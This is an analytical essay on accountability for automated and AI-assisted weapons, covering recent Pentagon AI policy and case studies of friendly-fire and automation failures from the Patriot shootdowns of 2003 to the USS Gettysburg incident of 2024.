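There is better evidence on how the Pentagon follows its wider AI policies, and it is discouraging. The directive requires AI in weapons to comply with the department's responsible-AI strategy. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on how the department applies that strategy. The office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's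 ambitions*). Officials told the auditors that AI projects, including weapons, did not always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The auditors looked at projects that included systems for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage. These findings do not show that anyone fielded an untested weapon, but they suggest that a commander should not assume that someone higher up has done every check.

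### The update President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The new version was to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

It is not clear whether the department missed the deadline or issued a new version without announcing it. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed the version of 25 January 2023 in mid-August, and no news report of a replacement had surfaced by early December. The memorandum also called for a classified annex. Until a new version appears, outsiders can hold the department only to the 2023 text. Commanders who have to follow unpublished rules can still know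 what those rules require, but the public cannot judge whether they complied.

NSPM-11 holds commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for meeting, at every level, duties about free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. That provision does not cover strikes that go wrong, and it adds nothing to the command regulations on that subject.

Other parts of the memorandum could make systems more predictable. National security agencies must make sure that AI is reliable, controllable and robust. The memorandum defines robust AI as AI that performs well even outside the conditions it was built for. Officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods and develop an AI curriculum for national security staff. Standard tests would help an officer like Baker ask where an error rate came from and understand the answer.

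The memorandum also requires suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or materially changing a system the armed forces depend on. This removes one source of surprise for commanders, because a contractor can't secretly replace the software. It also leaves the government to decide whether to switch off a system that its maker has come to distrust.

This provision followed a dispute about who sets the limits on military use of AI. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. The department can reasonably argue that elected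 governments should decide how to use weapons, and this fits a doctrine that holds military personnel responsible. But a supplier often knows best where its model fails. If its contract can't restrict dangerous uses, the department has to learn about those failures some other way and tell the officers who use the model.

### Congress and a new command

Congress could replace some of this policy with law. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). In mid-October the Senate's version was still a draft, with dozens of pages on autonomous weapons and AI. Horowitz and Kahn think misunderstandings about autonomy have already influenced the draft, and they criticise the detail of the regulation.

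They are right that a poorly defined rule could cover old and useful defences along with new weapons. But a law has the advantage that the department can't rewrite it on its own, as it can a directive. The effect of a provision like Kelly's depends on what counts as authority. If authority means approving each target, the provision would prohibit weapons that the directive now allows. If deciding to launch is enough, the provision would repeat the directive's standard of appropriate human judgement in different words, and an inquiry would have the same trouble applying it.

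The Pentagon is also reorganising the people who build and use these weapons. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo dated 30 November that sets the command's timetable, and describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The department plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation passes.

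The command would have "service-like authorities", including some power to acquire weapons. Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves designing, testing and certifying weapons to the services, and using them to combatant commanders. Special Operations Command already does both. If the new command works the same way, its commander could order the tests, read the results and decide where to use the weapon. Full responsibility would be much fairer for that commander than for Baker, who had to rely on somebody else's figure. But testers would then work for a commander whose approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned weapons, and a tester who found a 10% error rate would have to report it to the person whose deadline it threatens.

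## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Years before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, testers found that the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, sometimes mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. The Army took it to war without fully correcting this fault, and in less than two weeks Patriots shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his F-16. The Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data, so its mistakes should be easier to trace than a neural network's, but investigators still disagree about parts of what happened.

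### What a crew sees and can stop

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit. The computer classifies each object the radar tracks by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an electronic query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically with the right code. The soldiers see the classification as a symbol on a digital map, which marks the object as, for example, a friend, an unknown aircraft or a ballistic missile. If they have time, they can open another page of data that shows whether the object is flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

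John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space, a task for which commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. The Army at first told Patriot units not to use automatic mode, but that changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence what the computer does next.

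### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet. A Patriot crew on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, and the Patriot missile killed both airmen instantly.

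This account comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which mentions no order from a higher headquarters. The battery was working largely alone. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. No one had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure. If the transponder had lost all power, the missing codes may have made no difference.

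The ministry says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The ministry and Hawley may have measured different intervals, but the difference matters because the British investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change. With a minute, the crew could realistically have waited, but this is much less realistic if they had ten seconds and believed a missile was about to hit.

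### The F-16

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. According to a US Central Command statement reported by Fox News, the pilot fired a radar-homing missile that damaged the battery's radar. Nobody was hurt. CBS News, in *The Patriot Flawed?*, reported that the pilot had received a warning that a radar was targeting him and believed it belonged to an enemy missile system. Nobody on the ground had told him otherwise, and he decided on his own to fire.

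Much less is known about what happened inside the battery. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the unit, recalled a flash of white light and said everyone thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing, but StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says, without citing a source, that the crew had taken cover and left the system on automatic, and that the software recognised the jet as friendly. No inquiry has published what the screen showed or how long the crew had, so this incident is weak evidence about the Patriot's software, but it shows how little pilots trusted the batteries by then. A history of the war quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* describes aircrews making violent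 manoeuvres and frantic radio calls to get Patriot radars to drop their lock on them.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before firing.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back from a bombing mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that he had named Patriot batteries among his main worries in his last email home. One battery identified his jet as an Iraqi ballistic missile and told the battalion's command post, which accepted the label. Seconds later, the crew of Echo, a second battery nearer the front, also saw what appeared to be a missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports, citing Army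 sources, that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position. Central Command said in its summary of the inquiry that the matching reports had made all three crews "increasingly confident", according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

The tactical director, the officer who ran the air battle from the command post, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Echo was still in automatic mode, so two missiles launched without further command. Hawley believes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a ready launcher would fire by itself. If so, nobody in the battalion decided to shoot at that moment, even though the standby rule was meant to add a human decision.

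Navy officials told White's father that White saw the missiles and turned, but they hit him less than ten seconds later. The soldiers had not opened the page of data that would have shown the target's speed. When the target disappeared from their screens, they celebrated, believing they had stopped an Iraqi missile. About 100 miles to the south, another battery nearly shot down White's wingman, whose symbol had also changed to that of a ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to check the flight data.

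Investigators have not agreed on what the computers detected. Central Command said that the operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false missile track, and that the interceptor, searching for a target with its own radar, found White's jet. According to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working, which made an exact reconstruction nearly impossible.

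### What the inquiries found

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry examined the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage and read statements from British and American witnesses. It found eight contributory factors:

- the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles;
- its rules of engagement for such missiles;
- its firing doctrine and the crew's training;
- the battery's isolation;
- its IFF procedures;
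- the Tornado's faulty transponder;
- the planning of aircraft routes and airspace;
- misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

Programmers had based the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. This made the criteria so broad that a descending jet could match them.

US Central Command's inquiry into the same shootdown blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed its procedures and was not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it also examined the rules themselves and concluded that they had contributed to the deaths. An inquiry that only checks whether a crew followed the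 rules can correctly clear the crew and still miss much of what went wrong.

Central Command did find that the soldiers who shot down the F/A-18 had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status", as quoted in NBC News's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (2004). Central Command's published summary left out which procedures they had broken and why the jet was misidentified as a missile.

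The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, set up a task force that spent ten months taking evidence from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command and Raytheon, the Patriot's main contractor. The full report is classified, but in the public summary (Defense Science Board, 2005) the task force called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because the system had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting. The task force blamed the friendly-fire incidents on complex chains of failures, though it often had too little data to establish exact causes. It identified three weaknesses: encrypted IFF performed very badly, the coalition's air-defence systems shared too little information, and the Patriot was too automatic for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

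The fourth inquiry began when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the human side of the shootdowns. He wanted to know how his branch had reached a point where such incidents were, in Hawley's words, "almost inevitable", rather than get another account of each soldier's actions. In 2004 Hawley and his colleagues read the official inquiries, interviewed experts and watched crews train.

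They concluded that designers had automated the Patriot without working out what that left for people to do, or whether people could do it. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". The Army drilled them in routines and put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. This led to automation bias, but Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, because they had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army's own board of inquiry was just as critical of the institution, judging the Patriot "too lethal" for soldiers with so little preparation.

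### A rare error among 41,000 flights

Hawley reports that 18% of the Patriot's engagements by American units were fratricides, meaning attacks on their own side. Two of the eleven engagements were fratricides, and the other nine were against Iraqi missiles. Because the numbers are so small, one fewer fratricide would have made the figure 10%, and one more would have made it 25%. If the eleven engagements were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 2% to 52%.

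The figure also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two shootdowns would have been about 2% of engagements. The rate is far lower when measured against friendly flights, since coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down about one in 20,000. An officer could honestly say that the system hit the wrong target in almost a fifth of its engagements or that it left 99.995% of friendly flights unharmed.

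The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, though the actual figure is closer to 4,600 to 1. At that ratio, even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms. The table shows how many friendly flights the computers would label as ballistic missiles at different error rates, and what share of all missile alerts would be false, assuming the computers also detected all nine real missiles.

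| Friendly flights mislabelled | False alerts in 41,000 flights | Share of missile alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% |

Even if a system labelled 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, four out of five of its missile alerts would be false. The real situation was probably worse, because several of the roughly 60 batteries could see the same aircraft. The task force estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At one error in 100,000, two million observations would produce 20 false alerts. The computer would correct most of these, but a crew trained to fire early might fire before it did.

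Confirmation from a second battery greatly reduces mistakes if the two batteries' errors are independent. If each mislabels one flight in 1,000, both will mislabel the same flight only once in a million. But the errors may not have been independent in White's case. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes how Patriot radars that worked close together and followed the same aircraft could create "ghost tracks" of missiles. If both batteries saw the same ghost track, the second added no evidence that the missile was real, although the soldiers naturally took their agreement as proof.

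### Who could have foreseen it

Hawley had warned against the automatic mode in a 1992 paper and had argued the point with the people developing the system and its training. A specialist on the Army's inquiry team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq. This is Hawley's own account, and he has an interest in it, but other evidence supports him. CBS News found a 1996 Pentagon report describing "very high" levels of fratricide in tests. In exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, Patriot crews fired simulated missiles at friendly aircraft, and in one case would have destroyed four F-16s flying in formation. The Defense Science Board said that many exercises had shown poor IFF performance, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

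More warnings came just before the invasion. Riggs cites an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. In February, Riggs was in a battalion command post in Kuwait when a Raytheon employee rushed in and shouted, "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer there was writing daily reports about the false tracks for higher command, and the battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon.

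These warnings reached different people. There is no sign that the crew that shot down the Tornado had heard any of them, and its training had not covered false alarms. That crew could not have foreseen the risk or the event. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case worked in the battalion where Riggs had seen false tracks in February, and the F/A-18 was shot down ten days after the Tornado. An officer in that position had the kind of specific notice of the risk that courts look for in superior responsibility cases. But according to Riggs's sources, this track looked more credible than the earlier false ones, so the director could have known that some alerts would be false without being able to tell that this one was.

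Testers, program officials and senior commanders could not have predicted White's death either, but they had years to change the software, the training or the rules, while the director had seconds. The commanders also had a simple remedy in tighter rules of engagement, because Iraq's air force never took off and any aircraft in the sky belonged to the coalition. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, told the *Los Angeles Times* that if Patriots could not tell a plane from a missile, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". Commanders feared that Iraq would fire missiles with chemical warheads and that such rules would make crews too slow to stop them. But weighing those dangers was the commanders' job, and after the Tornado they knew that the existing rules could lead crews to shoot down friendly aircraft.

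### Training or software

Hawley and the Defense Science Board both say that one problem was training that taught crews to trust the computer. Ding argues that the problem began earlier, with how the military buys software. It usually follows a fixed sequence of requirements, design, construction and testing, and the people who will use the software have little say until the end, when changes are slow and expensive. In 1985, Raytheon won a contract to modernise the Patriot's software. Ding argues that Raytheon's engineers met their technical requirements and left operators to deal with the system's errors. Nobody tested whether the operators could do this until it was too late to change the basic design.

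He gives an earlier example from 1991, when a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's computer lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the system running that long.

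Ding thinks even experienced crews could not have reduced the risk much in 2003, because they had too little time and information. This seems right for the Tornado but too pessimistic for the F/A-18. The battery that spared White's wingman used the same software, and its officers ignored an order to launch because they had time to look. The next day, Echo's screens showed 15 missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with its command post. Its officers had authority to fire but chose not to because they no longer trusted the system. In both cases, sceptical officers may have prevented a mistaken launch. A crew trained to be sceptical from the start might have opened the page showing White's speed.

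The two explanations also overlap more than Ding suggests. He relies heavily on Hawley, who criticises the Army's buying process in similar terms and traces the crews' mistakes to decisions made years earlier, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Neither explanation fully accounts for the criteria that led the system to classify a descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The British board objected that the criteria did not suit Iraq. That was a failure to prepare the system for a particular war, which can happen even with well-designed software and well-trained crews.

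### Who answered for the deaths

Central Command announced in May 2004 that no one had been charged or disciplined over the Tornado. In December, 20 months after White's death, a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted" in his case either. An Army board had recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer's reprimand for failing to stop the missiles after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and accused the board of judging in hindsight. If the spokeswoman's statement covered everyone involved, the reprimand was never issued.

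On paper, the full-responsibility doctrine made commanders answerable for both shootdowns whether or not they could have foreseen them. Yet no one was publicly held accountable or made a scapegoat. The only punishment known to have been proposed was for the officer who had the least time to think. The published accounts mention no sanction against a battalion commander, a more senior officer, a Pentagon official or Raytheon.

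That officer had some chance to prevent White's death, by checking the data before giving the order or by aborting the missiles. A mild reprimand would not have been plainly unjust, since the officer should have known what the order would do. It would have become scapegoating if the inquiries had stopped there, but the British board, the Defense Science Board and the Army Research Laboratory all examined design, equipment or training. They could only recommend changes, however, and none was asked to decide whether anyone who made decisions in those areas had been negligent.

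White's widow could not realistically sue the Army because, as Fox News reported, the armed forces are immune from most lawsuits by service members and their families. She sued Raytheon instead, alleging that it had sold the Patriot knowing that the system often mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Raytheon replied that the Army had known and accepted the system's limits, and that soldiers could have prevented the accident by following procedure. The failures it alleged included the unchecked data, the missing order to destroy the missiles in flight, and the Army's decision not to link the Patriots to the radar aircraft that was correctly tracking White as friendly. It also suggested that White might not have switched on his IFF.

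The Secretary of the Army claimed that the evidence about the Patriot's software and rules of engagement was a state secret. Judge Richard Stearns agreed and dismissed the family's suit in December 2008. Stearns (2008) wrote in his *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* that the family could have made an initial case from public information, but Raytheon could not have defended itself fairly without revealing secrets. Raytheon blamed the Army for accepting a known risk, and the Army's secrecy claim prevented a jury from testing that argument.

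The public explanation was therefore partial and slow. The British summary clearly explains the Tornado shootdown, but it took 14 months to appear. The Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report* attributes the delay partly to difficulty getting usable technical data from the United States. White's family waited longer for an official summary that did not explain the central mistake. White's father, a former military pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. He had earlier told Riggs that he feared low-ranking soldiers would become scapegoats for technical problems.

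### What the Army changed

The quickest and most drastic change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. From then on a battery needed specific permission for each engagement, and getting it often takes longer than an incoming ballistic missile allows. Hawley says that this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, though Iraq had no more missiles for it to shoot at. A similar restriction was still in place in 2017.

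The British recommended testing each aircraft's IFF with a ground station after take-off and modifying the Tornado to warn its crew of every kind of transponder failure. The US Army revised the Patriot's software and added a battalion-level centre to give the people making firing decisions a better view of the airspace. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught soldiers how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley considered the most important change to be the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong.

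The reforms did not solve the problem. In a 2006 trial of the new software, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Army evaluators concluded that the system now demanded more skill than the Army's training standard provided, but those who asked to release the software to units mostly ignored this. Eleven years later, Hawley reported that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s, and New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described conflicting reports about whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter jet was to blame.

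## Four other failures of automated systems and who was punished

The US armed forces publicly punished no one for the Patriot shootdowns. After other failures of military automation, consequences for the people in charge varied widely. One American captain later received a medal, another pleaded guilty at a court-martial, and an Iranian court sentenced the commander of a missile unit to 13 years in prison. If punishment followed what people could foresee, the heaviest penalties would go to those who had the clearest warnings and the best chance to act on them.

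### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracks, displays them to the crew and guides the ship's missiles. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving to attack. Captain Will Rogers gave permission to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

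Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly. Its tapes showed a steady climb and a reply on a civilian identification code. But a sailor reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still querying the area around the airport after the airliner had left it. Others called out that the aircraft was descending. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a changing number on a small display. Later analysts suggested that crew members may also have looked up the wrong flight, because the data network had reassigned the airliner's first track number to a distant American aircraft that was descending.

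Rogers had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft did not answer his ship's radio warnings. For years, aircraft had been expected to prove themselves friendly, and one that failed to do so would almost certainly be treated as hostile (U.S. Naval Institute, 1989). But one of his officers called out that this might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. It was therefore possible to reach the right conclusion from the available data, though the Sides was not in a gun battle at the time.

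Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed. He concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack led the crew to misread accurate data. But the system's main display was designed without the information the crew most needed.

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a separate proposal to send a letter of censure to the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, and in 1990 Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his service as captain. The Navy worked on the displays and paid for a long research programme on decisions under stress. The United States never admitted legal fault, but in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. Its public account was incomplete for years. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior military officer at the time of the shootdown,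 did not confirm until 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

### The steering controls of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten American sailors died in the collision. The accident is relevant, though it involved no weapon, because the crew lost control of a machine that was working, and the Navy had to decide how far up the chain of command to assign blame.

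The ship's crew controlled its course and speed from touch-screen consoles. Shortly before the collision, Commander Alfredo Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both, and ordered a sailor at the next console to take over the speed. The crew transferred the steering as well without realising it. They had chosen a backup mode in which a sailor at any console could take the steering without agreement from the one who had it. The helmsman found his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering. The controls for the two propeller shafts had also come unlinked on the screen, so when the second sailor tried to slow the ship, only one shaft slowed and the ship swung further to the left. The tanker hit it about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

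Sanchez could hardly have predicted that sequence. But his officers had advised him to call the most experienced team to the bridge before the ship entered the crowded strait, and he had decided to wait. That precaution would have helped against many kinds of error, including ones nobody had thought of. His superiors were better placed to know about the consoles. The Navy had installed them with minimal instructions, and some of the sailors on watch had come from a ship with different controls. The chief petty officer who was supposed to train others on the system had received less than an hour of training on it.

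In its own report, the Navy emphasized the crew's poor seamanship and confusion. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The Board listed the backup steering mode as a contributing factor.

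The Navy first accused Sanchez of negligent homicide. He pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, received a reprimand, gave up $6,000 in pay and agreed to retire. The chief petty officer also pleaded guilty and lost a rank.

Unusually, senior officers lost their posts too. Two months earlier, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald had collided with a cargo ship, killing seven sailors. Within days of the second accident, the Navy removed the vice admiral who commanded the fleet. It later dismissed two more officers in the ships' chain of command and forced out the admiral in charge of its surface forces. Inquiries into the two collisions found that the crews were badly trained, overworked and short of sleep, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Navy tightened its rules on training and rest, and decided to replace the touch-screen throttles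 with physical ones.

### Flight PS752 and the missile crew

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, a Ukrainian airliner took off from Tehran. Iran's air defences were on high alert for a counter-attack. A mobile Tor unit of the Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 176 people on board. For three days Iran denied shooting down the airliner.

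According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew moved the unit and failed to realign its radar with north, which left an error of more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be a target approaching Tehran. The operator tried to report it to a command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the permission his orders required. A Revolutionary Guards general said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

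On this account, the crew's guilt depends mainly on its failure to realign the radar. Realignment was a routine step, and a trained crew should have known what would happen if they skipped it. With a badly aligned radar and no contact with headquarters, the operator could not have found out what the target was in ten seconds, though he could have held his fire. The authorities knew of a much larger danger, because several airliners had already left the same airport that morning and flown over nervous missile crews. They could have closed the airspace. A Canadian government team reported in 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It blamed Iran's senior civil and military officials for the conditions that made the mistake possible, and criticised Iran's account for blaming a few low-ranking people.

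A military court in Tehran tried ten members of the armed forces and announced its verdict in April 2023. The unit's commander was sentenced to 13 years, and the nine others to between one and three. The association of victims' families rejected the trial as a sham because the court had not tried the people who kept the airspace open. Outsiders know little about what Iran changed in its air defences afterwards, and the only detailed account of the radar error comes from Iran, whose own forces fired.

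Iran imposed harsher punishment than any American authority did in these cases, but its trial also comes closest to scapegoating. The commander may well have deserved a conviction, but the people who had hours to prevent the disaster, and needed no technical knowledge to foresee it, were never tried.

### USS Gettysburg and the two Super Hornets

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two airmen in the first jet ejected moments before a missile destroyed it, and both survived. The Gettysburg fired at the second jet 92 seconds later and was about to attack a third when someone on board yelled "abort", according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). The second jet's crew considered ejecting too,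 but they saw the missile's motor burn out, and it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them.

The Truman and its escorts had entered the Red Sea a week earlier to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that was attacking merchant ships. The Gettysburg ran the group's air defences. A few hours before the shootdown, the Truman's aircraft bombed Houthi targets, and the Houthis replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected.

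Friendly jets can identify themselves to a cruiser by answering its IFF query and by reporting their position over Link 16, a military data network. Both systems were unreliable on the Gettysburg. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes witnesses who described outdated IFF replies on the screen, encrypted replies that never appeared, and replies that the computers failed to match with other tracks. Air Force Times reported that Link 16 had been failing for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening.

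Several ordinary events then coincided. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew reduced its radar coverage until shortly before firing the missiles. The radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. The watch was changing over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists most of these problems but states that no mechanical failure contributed, which contradicts its own list. The returning jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

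The new watch did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). A contact's silence is evidence that it is a missile only if the equipment would have picked up a friendly aircraft's reply. Suppose a working IFF gets an answer from 99% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. Silence then makes the odds that a contact is a missile 100 times higher. If the equipment misses half of all friendly replies, silence only doubles the odds. The sailors treated weak evidence as very strong evidence, and the investigators traced their error to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

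#### What the captain could have known

The Navy published its heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. It put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The investigators wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They also accepted that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him.

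Investigators held that Captain Justin Hodges could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and his sailors' lack of proficiency. In legal terms this is close to "should have known", and the evidence for it is fairly good, because the symptoms had been visible for weeks. But the crew did not report the failures properly up the chain of command, so it is uncertain how much he knew about them that night. Hodges told investigators that he was surprised when commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to air defence, and that he called his superiors to raise his concern.

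Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more sympathetic account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the investigation came out. Citing unnamed sources, he says that the Navy rushed the ship's command software into service with serious faults and did not tell the ship about them. Encrypted IFF replies, position reports over Link 16, and warnings from the operators who recognise aircraft by their radar emissions could all get stuck in the computer. Eyer says that one of those operators identified the jet correctly but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report never arrived.

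The published findings support part of this. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. Hodges could not have diagnosed a hidden defect in code that engineers ashore had written. But if he knew that his identification equipment kept failing, that alone was a reason to demand another check before firing. Eyer also faults the ship, saying that it never reported the breakdown of another system that would have identified the jet, and that following its own procedures might have prevented the shootdown.

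#### What others could have known

Many people besides Hodges had relevant information. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". On the carrier, the group's legal adviser noticed friendly symbols on a track that the cruiser's crew had called a missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the carrier's battle watch gave no order to hold fire.

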